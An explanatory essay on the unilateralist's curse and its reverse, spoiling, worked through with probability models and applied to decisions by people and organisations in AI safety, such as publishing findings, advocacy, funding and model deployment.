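# The unilateralist's curse as a reason for AI safety actors to hold back

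## What the unilateralist's curse is

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group of well-meaning actors to take a harmful action too often when any one of them can take it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, made the argument statistically and derived a rule of conduct from it. People in AI safety cite it as a reason to defer to their peers, or not to act at all.

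The paper's first example is a hypothetical case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the finding could help people build defences against such a virus, but it could also show someone how to make a terrible weapon. Nearly everyone in the group thinks the risk is too great. One member disagrees and mentions the finding at a conference, and the details soon become public.

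The scientists were all unselfish and cared about the same thing, and the one who talked may have been as good a judge as the others. His estimate of the value of publishing happened to be the highest in the group. Any one member could let the secret out, so whether it stayed secret depended on the highest estimate.

Real cases are less tidy but can follow the same pattern. A research team bought gene fragments by mail order and assembled them into a working horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox. Two leading journals rejected the write-up before PLOS One published it in January 2018, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). One willing journal was enough, whatever reasons the first two had. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the experiment itself was an instance of the curse, since work that ninety-nine scientists in a hundred would leave alone still gets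 done if the other one pursues it. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Either company could have published alone, but they consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, and kept their methods to themselves.

### The model

Suppose $N$ actors are each considering the same initiative, and its true value for the common good, $V^*$, is the same whoever carries it out. Each actor has an estimate equal to $V^*$ plus an independent random error. The actors are naive, meaning each goes ahead whenever their own estimate is above zero, without allowing for what they could infer from the others' choices.

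Write $F(x)$ for the probability that an error comes out at $x$ or below. If the initiative is harmful, so that $V^*$ is negative, an actor correctly holds back as long as their error stays below $-V^*$, which happens with probability $F(-V^*)$. All $N$ hold back with probability $F(-V^*)^N$. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N.$$

Suppose errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and $V^* = -1$, so the initiative's harm is about the size of a typical error in judging it. $F(1)$ is 0.841, so a single actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 29% with two actors, 49.9% with four, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues describe the risk as passing 50% at four actors, but it is slightly below 50%.

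The worse an initiative is, the more actors it takes to create the same risk that one of them goes ahead. At $V^* = -2$, a lone actor errs only about 2% of the time, but with twenty actors there is still a 37% chance that at least one goes ahead. In another of the paper's examples, any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth does it anyway.

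Having more actors makes a good initiative more likely to go ahead. At $V^* = +1$, a single actor wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but the initiative is missed only if every actor holds back, and with five actors the chance of that is about one in ten thousand. A larger group of naive actors therefore almost never misses a good initiative, but it quite often undertakes a bad one.

The curse arises even when each actor's judgement is unbiased, with errors symmetric around zero. The skew comes entirely from the rule that one yes is enough. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper behind the article, proved that the risk climbs towards certainty as $N$ grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the initiative is so bad that no possible error could make it look good. They also found that the risk still grows with $N$ when actors lean towards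 pessimism. For some group sizes the curse might usefully cancel that pessimism, though they thought this might be rare.

The harm doesn't have to be permanent either. The problem is worse when an initiative can't be reversed, but undoing a mistake also takes effort, and people who disagree can end up with one side repeatedly undoing what the other does.

Selfish actors can also do too much harm, but that is a different problem with different remedies, and so is a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of competition to build artificial general intelligence, uses the name "unilateralist's curse" for its finding that developers who most fear catastrophe, and who trust their own safety work more than a rival's, have the strongest incentive to race. That effect depends on who gets there first, whereas in the original model it makes no difference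 who acts and the actors are not competing.

### Auctions and juries

Economists already knew a version of this from auctions, called the winner's curse. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described it in 1971, after noticing how poorly drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had paid. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains the reasoning. The oil under a tract is worth roughly the same to every company, and each company bids based on its own experts' estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is probably too high.

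The effect can occur even when a group is too pessimistic on average, because the decision can still fall to someone who is too optimistic. In an experiment that Thaler describes, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions among MBA students, each for a jar whose contents were worth $8. The students' average estimate of the value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse have the same statistical structure, but the people involved have different goals. A bidder wants a good deal for herself, and if she overpays, the loss is mostly hers. The actor in a unilateralist case is trying to benefit everyone, and everyone bears the consequences of a mistake.

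In theory, a bidder can avoid the winner's curse by asking what the tract is worth if she wins, meaning that nobody else thought as highly of it, and bidding accordingly. Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, use the term only for the failure to make this correction. The unilateralist's curse can be read the same way, as affecting only naive actors, who don't make such a correction, rather than everyone who can act alone.

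The curse can seem to conflict with the familiar idea that groups judge better than individuals, classically stated in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each member independently has the same chance of being right, above one half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (for odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. Bostrom and colleagues state the theorem more loosely, in terms of the group's average estimate, but the contrast they draw holds for both versions.

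The five actors facing an initiative of value −1 meet Condorcet's conditions, and each has an 84% chance of judging it correctly. A majority vote would approve the harmful initiative only 3% of the time, but it goes ahead 58% of the time if any of them may act alone. The whole difference comes from the decision rule, since the people and their estimates are the same in both cases.

The two results differ because they depend on different estimates. As a group grows, the average of its estimates gets closer to the true value, while the highest estimate moves further from it. James Smith and Robert Winkler quantified this gap in a 2006 paper on a related problem, in which one person chooses the option that looks best. The EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes their finding that the highest of three unbiased estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true value. *The Optimizer's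 Curse and How to Beat It* reports a gap of about two standard deviations for thirty estimates.

Both results assume that people's errors are independent, which is seldom true in real groups. People who read the same reports and trained in the same methods tend to make the same mistakes. This weakens both the jury theorem and the curse. If five actors shared every error, they would act as one, and the 58% would fall to 16%. The risk in a close-knit field that shares most of its evidence is probably somewhere between the two figures, so treating everyone who could act as independent would overstate the danger.

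### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative, whatever the others do. This definition excludes many cases in which people act on their own judgement. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it applies in practice. One of his examples is a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug and sees signs of possible side effects. Armstrong says the researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on to the next stage of development, because the later stages exist largely to catch such dangers. An over-optimistic researcher cannot put the drug on the market alone.

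For situations that do qualify, Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity: when acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation, "reduce your likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or ..." to the level expected in advance to lift the curse. A policy lifts the curse if, were everyone to adopt it, the curse would no longer cause either too many initiatives or too few.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes three ways of complying with the principle. The most direct is to share information and reasoning before anyone decides. If the five actors pooled their estimates and went by the average, the harmful initiative would go ahead about 1% of the time. But the actors may not know who the others are, and talking takes time. In the HIV case, the dispute is over whether to explain the finding to more people at all. People also often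 still disagree after sharing everything relevant.

An actor who cannot consult the others can instead adjust their own belief, as the careful bidder does. A scientist's decision to publish changes the outcome only if all the others have considered publishing and declined. The scientist should therefore estimate how good publication would be on the assumption that everyone else judged it harmful, and this estimate will usually be lower than the initial one. In practice, this means going ahead only if the initial estimate is more than barely positive.

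Bostrom and colleagues doubted that most people could do the calculation, and auction experiments support that doubt. In the experiments by Kagel and Levin that Thaler reviews, bidders in small groups made about 65% of the profit that theory predicted. In groups of six or seven, where they should have bid more cautiously, they bid more aggressively and lost 88 cents per auction, against a predicted profit of $4.68. In a later study, construction managers, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students. Kagel and Levin add that bidders learn with enough experience but don't apply the lesson well in other settings. That is discouraging for anyone facing a unilateralist situation for the first time.

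The remaining approach is to change how actors behave without changing what they believe. Under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", an actor may go on thinking that the group is wrong, but lets the group or its institutions decide. Almost any norm that takes the decision away from the most optimistic member will work. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person able to act may do so. Their serious candidates are existing laws and customs, a majority vote, and, where nobody can hold a vote, an honest guess at how one would go. Who should count as a voter is a separate question. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines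 for resuming the research.

Under the principle, actors should be less likely to act alone, but in most cases the probability should not be zero. The table applies the model to five actors under different rules, for a harmful initiative and a good one of the same size.

| Rule | Harmful initiative goes ahead ($V^* = -1$) | Good initiative goes ahead ($V^* = +1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five may act, each naively | 58% | 99.99% |
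| One of the five decides for all (the tallest, say) | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Act on the average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Everyone always abstains | 0% | 0% |

Universal abstention prevents every initiative, good or harmful. With these numbers, it does better than naive unilateral action if harmful initiatives outnumber good ones by more than about 1.7 to one, which is plausible. It does better than a majority vote only if the ratio is more than thirty to one. A group that never acts carries out too few good initiatives, which is as much a failure to reach the right level as carrying out too many bad ones.

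Armstrong likewise writes that a large technology company about to release something new to many people should take the curse into account. This "doesn't mean they shouldn't do it", only that they shouldn't rely on a naive first judgement alone. He says future artificial intelligence calls for extra caution because it carries a small chance of extreme harm and is new and poorly regulated, so society has few safeguards to catch one actor's mistake.

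Bostrom and colleagues apply the same analysis in reverse to spoiling, where one member can stop an initiative by vetoing it or withholding an indispensable contribution, so the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. Short definitions of the curse, such as the one on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, mention only harmful action. The dispute starts with this omission, because someone who knows only that half of the analysis is warned against acting alone but not against refusing alone.

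## The case for holding back

There is a serious argument for using the curse mainly as a warning against acting. Suppose someone in AI safety is considering a step, X, that nobody else has taken. The argument for leaving X alone goes like this:

1. Many people or organisations could do X alone.
2. They share a goal, so they would agree about X if they knew what it would lead to.
3. Each judges X independently, and each is sometimes wrong.
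4. X happens if any one of them does it.
5. Nobody has done it yet.
6. So the others have probably judged X harmful, and whoever favours it is probably mistaken.
7. So whoever favours X should not do it.

The first four premises describe a unilateralist situation, and the fifth adds evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how many others have considered X. Suppose each actor judges correctly nine times in ten, and X was initially as likely to be good as bad. If one actor favours X and one peer has rejected it, the two judgements cancel out and the odds stay even. If two peers have rejected it, the chance that X is good falls to 10%, and with three it is about 1%. These figures count only peers who considered X and rejected it, because someone who never considered it provides no evidence.

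An actor who has no idea what the others think can reach a similar conclusion by making the careful bidder's correction.

The argument matters more because people mostly don't make this correction already. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen et al., 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Participants often went ahead when the expected result looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Some also declined steps that looked good, because they didn't want sole responsibility for a bad outcome. Over-eagerness was usually the stronger tendency, but reluctance partly offset it when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Those conditions seem to fit the few companies able to release a leading AI system, so the experiments may support the argument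 better for open letters than for model releases.

### From acting less often to not acting

The last step of the argument goes from "be less likely to act" to "do not act". The principle of conformity supports only the weaker instruction. But one of the norms that Bostrom and colleagues suggest, guessing how a vote would go, can produce a flat prohibition. The norm makes unilateral action rarer across many people and occasions, but under it, an actor who knows that most of those able to do X are against it should not do X, however good it looks to her.

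"Don't do X" can be a correct application of the principle. People take the principle too far when they skip the vote and treat the mere possibility of disagreement as a reason to stop.

Practical advice often falls between the two. In *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, tells readers to consult informed people in the field about a project and try to reach a shared view of its value. It advises against going ahead if a significant minority still expects the project to do significant harm. This is stricter than a majority vote, because a minority can block the project. But the objection has to be that the project is harmful. Colleagues who merely think it useless, and who haven't thought about it much, give little reason to stop.

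How often this rule blocks good projects depends on how accurate the advisers are. Suppose ten advisers judge independently, and three objectors count as a significant minority. If each adviser is right 90% of the time, three or more will wrongly object to about 7% of good projects. If each is right 70% of the time, that rises to 62%. The rule therefore works well in fields where people can tell harmful projects from helpful ones. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area it recommends, partly because success there is hard to measure. Poor feedback makes mistakes more likely, but it also makes the advisers less reliable.

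The advice to hold back tends to lose its nuance as it spreads. In a 2018 talk on avoiding accidental harm, Dalton and Vollmer said that people easily reduce such discussions to "don't do projects", and they asked their audience not to take the talk that way.

### Ten organisations

In *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, Bradford Saad applies the argument to a young field. People in the field worry that some AI systems might come to have experiences that matter morally, and that people might then mistreat them on a large scale. Saad imagines ten organisations working to prevent such mistreatment, each with a 90% chance of judging correctly in difficult cases whether a step would help.

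AI companies then announce a new kind of system that is more likely than earlier ones to deserve moral consideration. Each organisation has to decide whether to make this a national political issue now. Waiting for the science to advance would probably lead to better laws, but they might come too late to prevent widespread mistreatment. In Saad's story, waiting is the right choice, and nine of the organisations see this, but the tenth makes it a political issue anyway.

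If they judge independently, the chance that all ten hold back is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

So the harmful step happens 65% of the time, even though each organisation is quite reliable. Saad's story, in which exactly one organisation gets it wrong, is the most likely outcome, at 39%. A majority of the ten would make the mistake only about once in 7,000 cases.

Saad then supposes that the organisations red-team their plans, deliberately searching for flaws before going ahead. Internal red-teaming cuts each organisation's error rate from 10% to 7%, and scrutiny by outsiders cuts it to 3%. The chance that all ten hold back rises to $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%. That is a large gain, but the harmful step still happens about a quarter of the time. For a 95% chance of avoiding it, each organisation could err only about once in 200 cases.

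Getting a second organisation to agree would help about as much as the red-teaming. If the harmful step needed the agreement of any two of the original ten organisations, each still wrong 10% of the time, it would go ahead 26% of the time. Saad uses a two-advocate case to show that the problem doesn't disappear when nobody can act alone. It does get much smaller, at least if the second organisation judges independently. In a small field it may not, since everyone talks to everyone else. If all ten organisations made the same mistakes, the harmful step would happen only 10% of the time, but asking a second one wouldn't lower that figure.

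Saad gives several reasons why real cases could be worse than the example. People tend to overrate ideas they came up with themselves. The organisations most prone to error will act alone more often, and will probably carry out their plans less well. People who are more willing to take risks will act first. As the field grows, more people will be able to take any given step.

Much of the essay concerns timing. If an advocate launches a movement before anyone else, that is some evidence that she is acting too early, and the evidence is stronger the further ahead of the others she is. Saad reads the principle of conformity as advice to act somewhat later than seems best when the danger is acting too soon. This supports delaying action but doesn't rule it out. Saad also accepts that acting alone can be beneficial when the possible harm is small and easy to undo, or when the actor bears the downsides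 and everyone shares the benefits.

### Warnings, funding and deployment

People have applied the same reasoning to more familiar decisions in AI safety, such as whether to warn the public that AI might kill everyone. Almost anyone can give this warning, and the idea is obvious. If most people who worry about AI have kept quiet, they have presumably considered speaking out and decided against it, perhaps because it would make the field look extreme without making AI any safer. Someone tempted to speak out should then ask what the others know. Many researchers have since given such warnings, so the argument's premise of widespread silence no longer holds.

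A rich donor might consider paying leading mathematicians and machine-learning researchers to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Anyone with enough money could try this, so if nobody seems to have done so, the donor might infer that it is a bad idea. But funders have reputational reasons to keep such a project quiet, so somebody may have tried it already or be trying it now. In that case, the donor would be wrong to infer that others had rejected the idea. The donor can check by asking around, which takes little effort compared with the project.

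The argument looks strongest for the deployment of a very powerful AI system. Suppose four developers could each release such a system, and they estimate the chance that it would kill everyone at 90%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The first three hold back, but the fourth considers a 0.1% risk acceptable and releases the system. The average of the four estimates is about 25%, roughly 250 times the estimate that led to the release.

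The developers might instead agree that the risk is 0.1% and disagree about whether it is worth taking. One might count extinction as roughly as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, while the others also count all the people who would never be born. The most permissive developer would still decide for everyone. But the argument for holding back would be missing a step, since the developers would no longer share a goal and the most permissive one wouldn't necessarily have made a mistake. The others could still object to being put at risk without their consent, but that objection doesn't depend on the statistics of error.

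A developer that discovered how to build such a system may also keep it secret, for fear of theft or of speeding up its rivals. It could still conclude that if others had made the same discovery and not used it, they probably had a good reason.

Competition can push developers to go ahead. A developer that races because it trusts only itself, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, has reason to distrust its estimates of the system's safety and of its own competence relative to its rivals, because people tend to get both wrong in their own favour. Even so, holding back isn't obviously the answer, because a less careful developer may go ahead in its place.

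### Where the curse matters most

A mistaken public statement and a mistaken deployment can both be cases of the curse, but they differ enormously in how much harm they could do. Armstrong suggests that the curse deserves most attention in areas without the kind of safeguards that would catch a dangerous malaria drug. He names tail risks, weakly regulated fields, and new technologies.

A tail risk is a small chance of an extremely bad outcome. Armstrong's example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous to study them. A virus could escape from the laboratory, or terrorists could copy the methods. When critics objected, the researchers cited internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, and the general value of knowledge. These are the normal tools of scientific safety, but Armstrong sees no reason to think they work for rare disasters.

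Rare disasters also leave little data, so people have to rely on models, whose estimates vary widely. This variation makes the curse stronger. For the five naive actors facing an initiative of value −1, doubling the typical error raises the chance that at least one goes ahead from 58% to 84%.

Armstrong uses leaded petrol as an example of weak regulation. In the 1920s governments had little ability to detect and control pollution, so nobody was likely to catch a mistake by the people who designed the fuel. He concludes that the designers should have taken much more care themselves. The same applies today wherever regulators are corrupt, badly run, or captured by the industry they oversee.

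New technologies often have no rules, because governments seldom regulate something before it exists. Armstrong worries less about small companies, since governments can more easily regulate their products after release. A large company can release a harmful but popular product to huge numbers of people before anyone responds, and the product's popularity then makes it hard to restrict.

He puts future AI in all three categories. Writing in 2016, he explicitly left out the AI of the time, an exemption that would be harder to defend now. His classification clearly covers releasing a powerful system, but it doesn't cover everything that people in AI safety do. A critical report about that system concerns the same technology, but publishing it carries much less risk of catastrophe, and journalists, companies and other researchers can answer it. An argument for extreme caution about the release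 therefore doesn't automatically apply to the report.

### Irreversibility and option value

The argument so far gives no reason to worry more about acting than about refusing. Armstrong notes in passing that the correction reverses when any one of several actors can block a project. The best reason to worry more about acting is that actions are often harder to undo than delays.

In 1859 many people in Australia could have released rabbits into the wild. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two and released them, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues present this as one of the clearer historical cases of unilateral action turning out badly. Austin could not undo the release, while anyone who had held back in 1859 could still have released rabbits a year later.

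Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, develop this point for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Option value is the expected value of having a choice available. They measure how irreversible a decision is by the direct cost of reversing it. A movement with no party allegiance, for example, keeps its options open by staying neutral, because it can become political at any time but may never persuade people that it is neutral again afterward.

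They add that people usually know least about the strategies that are hardest to reverse, because they haven't tried them yet. This lack of knowledge is more dangerous when one member can take such a step for the whole group. One of their examples is a movement's reputation for honesty, which a few members could ruin for everyone.

The problem gets worse over time, because a group that wants to avoid an irreversible step has to decide against it every time the question comes up, and one decision in favour is enough for the step to be taken. If the group's chance of taking the step is at least $p$ each year, the probability that it has done so after $t$ years is at least $1-(1-p)^t$, so it will almost certainly take the step eventually. This is the formula for the curse, with years in place of actors. At 2% a year, the chance over fifty years is 64%.

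Early on, 80,000 Hours promoted taking a well-paid job to give money away, partly because the idea attracted easy publicity. It later said several times that most people should not do this, but many people still think it is the organisation's main recommendation.

However, waiting is worthwhile only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more, according to the OECD's account of how cost-benefit analysis should handle irreversible choices. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, similarly argues that delaying a decision in effective altruism can be better only if people will know more later or the action itself will become more beneficial. Otherwise they will face the same decision with the same information, and will have lost time.

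In one of MichaelA's examples, drawing politicians' attention to an issue has a 60% chance of being a good idea, a 20% chance of making no difference and a 20% chance of being a bad idea. Suppose the good outcome is worth +1 and the bad one −1. Acting now is then worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 on average. If waiting a year would reveal which case holds, a patient actor would go ahead only in the good case, so waiting would be worth 0.6 on average. But if there is a chance $q$ that the opportunity disappears in the meantime, waiting is worth only $0.6(1-q)$, which is better than acting now only if $q$ is below one third.

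The result changes with the size of the possible harm. If the bad outcome is worth −3, acting now is worth nothing on average, and waiting is better as long as there is any chance that the opportunity will survive. Option value is therefore a strong argument against hastily deploying a system that might cause a catastrophe, but a weaker one against speaking to politicians, where the effects may also fade. MichaelA points out that other business may push the issue off politicians' agendas, or that they may have noticed it before long anyway.

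MichaelA also warns that delay can mean missing the one period in which a policy was open to influence. In AI, laws, technical standards and deployments can all close off options while a cautious actor waits. A researcher who holds back her criticism of a bill until the evidence is better may find that the legislature has already passed it. She can still make the same points, but she then has to persuade lawmakers to reopen a question they considered settled. Standards are far harder to change after companies have built products around them than during drafting, and deployed systems acquire users who depend on them.

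Saad's organisations face this problem too, since the better laws they are waiting for may come too late. Schubert and Garfinkel accept that option value matters less when the best opportunities are fleeting. They also describe a veto that is easy to reverse, in which one member of a group turns down an offer that stays open. Many refusals in AI safety are harder to reverse. A safety team that keeps quiet about a flaw until after a model's release can still publish what it knows, but it can no longer influence the decision to release the model.

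## The case that refusing is subject to the same curse

The unilateralist's curse can arise whenever one person can settle the outcome for a whole group, whether by acting or by refusing. The advice to hold back treats acting as the risky choice and leaves out the risk of refusing. If a project needs everybody's agreement, the person with the lowest estimate of its value decides whether it goes ahead. That estimate is probably too low, for the same reason that the highest of several estimates is probably too high.

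On this view, the curse applies to any outcome that one person can bring about alone. That could mean releasing an AI system, but it could equally mean cancelling a project or preventing a report from being published.

### Spoiling in the original paper

Bostrom and colleagues made this point themselves, with an example from Norse mythology. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world, alive or dead, weeps for him. Everything does except a giantess called Þökk, so Baldr has to stay. Þökk's refusal is a poor example of an honest mistake, because in the medieval Icelandic telling people suspected that she was Loki, who had arranged Baldr's death. But even if everyone had meant well, a single refusal would have been enough to keep Baldr in the underworld.

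Their everyday examples have the same form. A rehearsal may need the whole cast, a committee may need every member present for a quorum, and a treaty may take effect only once every signatory has ratified it.

Bostrom and colleagues also discuss the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In the early years, the Soviet Union used its veto to keep new members out of the UN. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. On 30 October 2026, Russia alone vetoed a draft on Western Sahara. National interest explains many of these vetoes, so they aren't clear cases of the curse, but Bostrom and colleagues think some may also reflect honest disagreement about the common good. They cite the 2011 American veto of a draft condemning Israeli settlements, which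 the United States defended by saying the resolution would hinder peace talks. A government could, however, give that reason for a veto it cast for other reasons.

They describe such cases as "formally equivalent to the original unilateralist curse, with merely the sign reversed". They therefore count spoiling as part of the curse, though they say they will sometimes mention only undertaking, for simplicity. The correction also reverses. Armstrong notes that people who could each block a project should raise their estimates of its benefit.

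### Publish or withhold

Whether a choice counts as acting or refusing often depends on how someone describes it. Suppose five scientists share a dangerous finding, any of them can publish it, and publication would be worth −1 in the units of the earlier model. Publishing the finding is then a harmful initiative that any one of them can undertake, and it goes ahead 58% of the time. The same situation can also be described as a good initiative, keeping the finding secret, which is worth +1. That initiative needs all five scientists, so any one of them can spoil it, and it fails 58% of the time.

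Now suppose the finding is useful, and the paper can be published only if all five scientists sign it, so any one of them can block it. There is then a 58% chance that the useful finding goes unpublished. The odds are the same whether a scientist who doesn't sign calls that a veto or a precaution, or just never gets round to it, because the paper needs every signature either way.

Saad makes a similar point in *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, calling unilateral action and required consensus "two sides of the same coin". In his story, the mistreatment of AI systems would stay out of national politics only if all ten organisations agreed to keep it out, although people wouldn't normally call staying quiet a joint project.

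Whether someone should worry about acting or about refusing depends less on how the choice is worded than on which outcome one person can produce even if everyone else wants the opposite.

### The model in reverse

Take a good initiative, so that $V^*$ is positive, and suppose it needs all $N$ actors. They are naive, as before, so each takes part if their own estimate is above zero. That happens whenever their error is above $-V^*$. If errors are symmetric around zero, its probability is $F(V^*)$. All $N$ take part with probability $F(V^*)^N$, so the initiative fails with probability

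$$P_{\text{fail}} = 1 - F(V^*)^N.$$

This is the earlier formula with the sign of $V^*$ changed, so the earlier figures apply here too. At $V^* = +1$, an initiative fails 58% of the time if it needs five actors and 97% of the time if it needs twenty.

Many projects can do without some of the people they ask. Suppose an initiative needs at least $k$ of the $N$ actors, and each of them independently takes part with probability $p$. It then goes ahead with probability

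$$\sum_{j=k}^{N}\binom{N}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{N-j}.$$

$p$ is 0.841 for a good initiative of value +1 and 0.159 for a harmful one of value −1. With five actors, the results are as follows.

| How many of the five must take part | Good initiative fails ($V^* = +1$) | Harmful initiative goes ahead ($V^* = -1$) |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 0.01% |
| Four | 18% | 0.3% |
| Three | 3% | 3% |
| Two | 0.3% | 18% |
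| Any one | 0.01% | 58% |

Good initiatives that need all five actors fail 58% of the time, compared with 18% for those that need only four of the five and 3% for those that need only three. The reversed curse is therefore at full strength only when every actor is needed. If a project needs only three of five people, one person's refusal doesn't veto it, and the project will probably go ahead.

The symmetry does not make every refusal as suspect as every unilateral act. When any one of five people can act alone, an overcautious person does almost no damage, because the other four can still act. The usual warning, which covers acting but not refusing, is then correct. If twenty researchers could each write a critical report about an AI company, one who decides against it has no reason to think the curse has distorted the outcome, unless the others are all leaving it to somebody else.

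In larger groups, one or two spares may not be enough. Among twenty actors of this accuracy, about three will misjudge a good initiative. If the initiative needs nineteen of them, it still fails 85% of the time. It fails 39% of the time if it needs seventeen, and 20% if it needs sixteen. A project is fairly safe from spoiling only if its spares outnumber the actors likely to object by mistake.

The Security Council has members in both positions. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member. If all fifteen members cared only about the common good and judged as well as the actors in the model, at least one of the five permanent members would veto a good draft 58% of the time. If all five supported it, it would fall short of nine votes only about once in 5,000 drafts, so almost all the risk to a good draft would come from the permanent members.

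Substitutes can also come from outside the group. States that fail to get a resolution can sometimes form a coalition and act without one, so a veto may weaken an action without preventing it. As with unilateral action, the problem would be smaller if the group's members shared the same errors.

### Vetoes that nobody intended to create

Formal vetoes like those of the Security Council are rare in research and advocacy, but people can end up with something close to one. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) describes how this happens on internet forums. A heckler's veto usually means stopping a speech by shouting the speaker down or objecting so loudly that the organisers give in. Davis had seen people cite the unilateralist's curse as a reason for censorship, and suspected that some were really protecting an interest group's power.

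An author who publishes a forum post that other members consider harmful is acting alone. Suppose the forum also has a board of pre-readers, any of whom can block a post before it appears. A pre-reader who blocks a post the rest of the board considers fine is also imposing an outlying judgement on everyone.

If any one of three pre-readers could block a post, and each judged correctly 84% of the time, the board would block 40% of good posts. If blocking took two of the three, it would block only 7% of them, but the share of harmful posts that got through would rise from 0.4% to 7%. That increase seems acceptable for ordinary posts, but probably not for instructions on making a dangerous virus.

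Davis suggests that on a forum, readers' votes might also be a sufficient check. If one author badly misjudges a post, the majority can vote it down until few people see it. This works only if hiding the post prevents the harm. It wouldn't help much if the post contained somebody's home address, because people could copy the address before the votes came in. Voters may also know less than the people who could have written the post.

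An objection can work like a veto even without a board. In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) calls this the "bureaucrat's curse", a name he credits to Nick Beckstead. Everyone has a veto over what others do, so the most pessimistic person decides. MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had seen something close to it in that movement. Someone asks for feedback on a plan, one person objects strongly, and going ahead then feels irresponsible, even when it would be right. He presents this as a risk alongside the unilateralist's curse, but Bostrom and colleagues had already described it as spoiling. His evidence is personal experience, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how often.

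The pattern could do a lot of damage if it is common. Suppose a planner consults ten advisers, each right 90% of the time, and drops the plan if any of them objects. She will drop 65% of her good plans. Saad's ten organisations take the harmful step at the same rate, by the same calculation. She will drop 88% of her good plans if she consults twenty advisers, and 19% if she consults two. Wide consultation is the standard remedy for acting rashly, but it makes this problem worse if the planner treats every objection as final.

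She could avoid this by still consulting widely but following the median view, as MacAskill recommends, rather than the most pessimistic one.

He also reports seeing people use unilateralism as an argument against competition, as though every organisation in the movement should be a monopoly. Applying the one-sided version of the curse this way can create the reversed problem. Suppose two organisations could each carry out a project. A good project is lost only if both reject it, which happens 2.5% of the time at the accuracy used above. If the movement lets only one of them work in the area, that organisation becomes indispensable, and the figure rises to 16%. In return, the chance that a harmful project goes ahead falls from 29% to 16%. That might be worth it for risky projects, but the people making the argument would also have to count the good projects lost.

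### One approval or all of them

Economists had studied the same trade-off about thirty years before Bostrom and colleagues published their article. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) noted that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and examined how those errors add up under different organisational structures. At one extreme, which they call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one unit approves it. At the other, a hierarchy, every level must approve it.

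The simplest comparison has two units in each organisation. If each unit judges correctly 84% of the time, the polyarchy accepts 29% of bad projects and rejects 2.5% of good ones. The hierarchy accepts 2.5% of bad projects and rejects 29% of good ones. The units judge equally well in both organisations, so reorganising them only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of $n$ members in which at least $k$ must approve. The members want the same thing but judge differently, as in the unilateralist's curse. Raising $k$ lets fewer bad projects through but loses more good ones. The best value of $k$ depends partly on what kinds of proposals the committee receives, which they summarise as

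$$\beta = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,z_2}{\alpha\, z_1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of proposals that are good, $z_1$ is the gain from a good one and $z_2$ is the loss from a bad one. If $\beta$ is 1, accepting proposals at random breaks even on average. A higher $\beta$ means bad proposals are more common or more damaging. If $\beta$ is 1 and members are equally likely to make either kind of mistake, majority rule is best.

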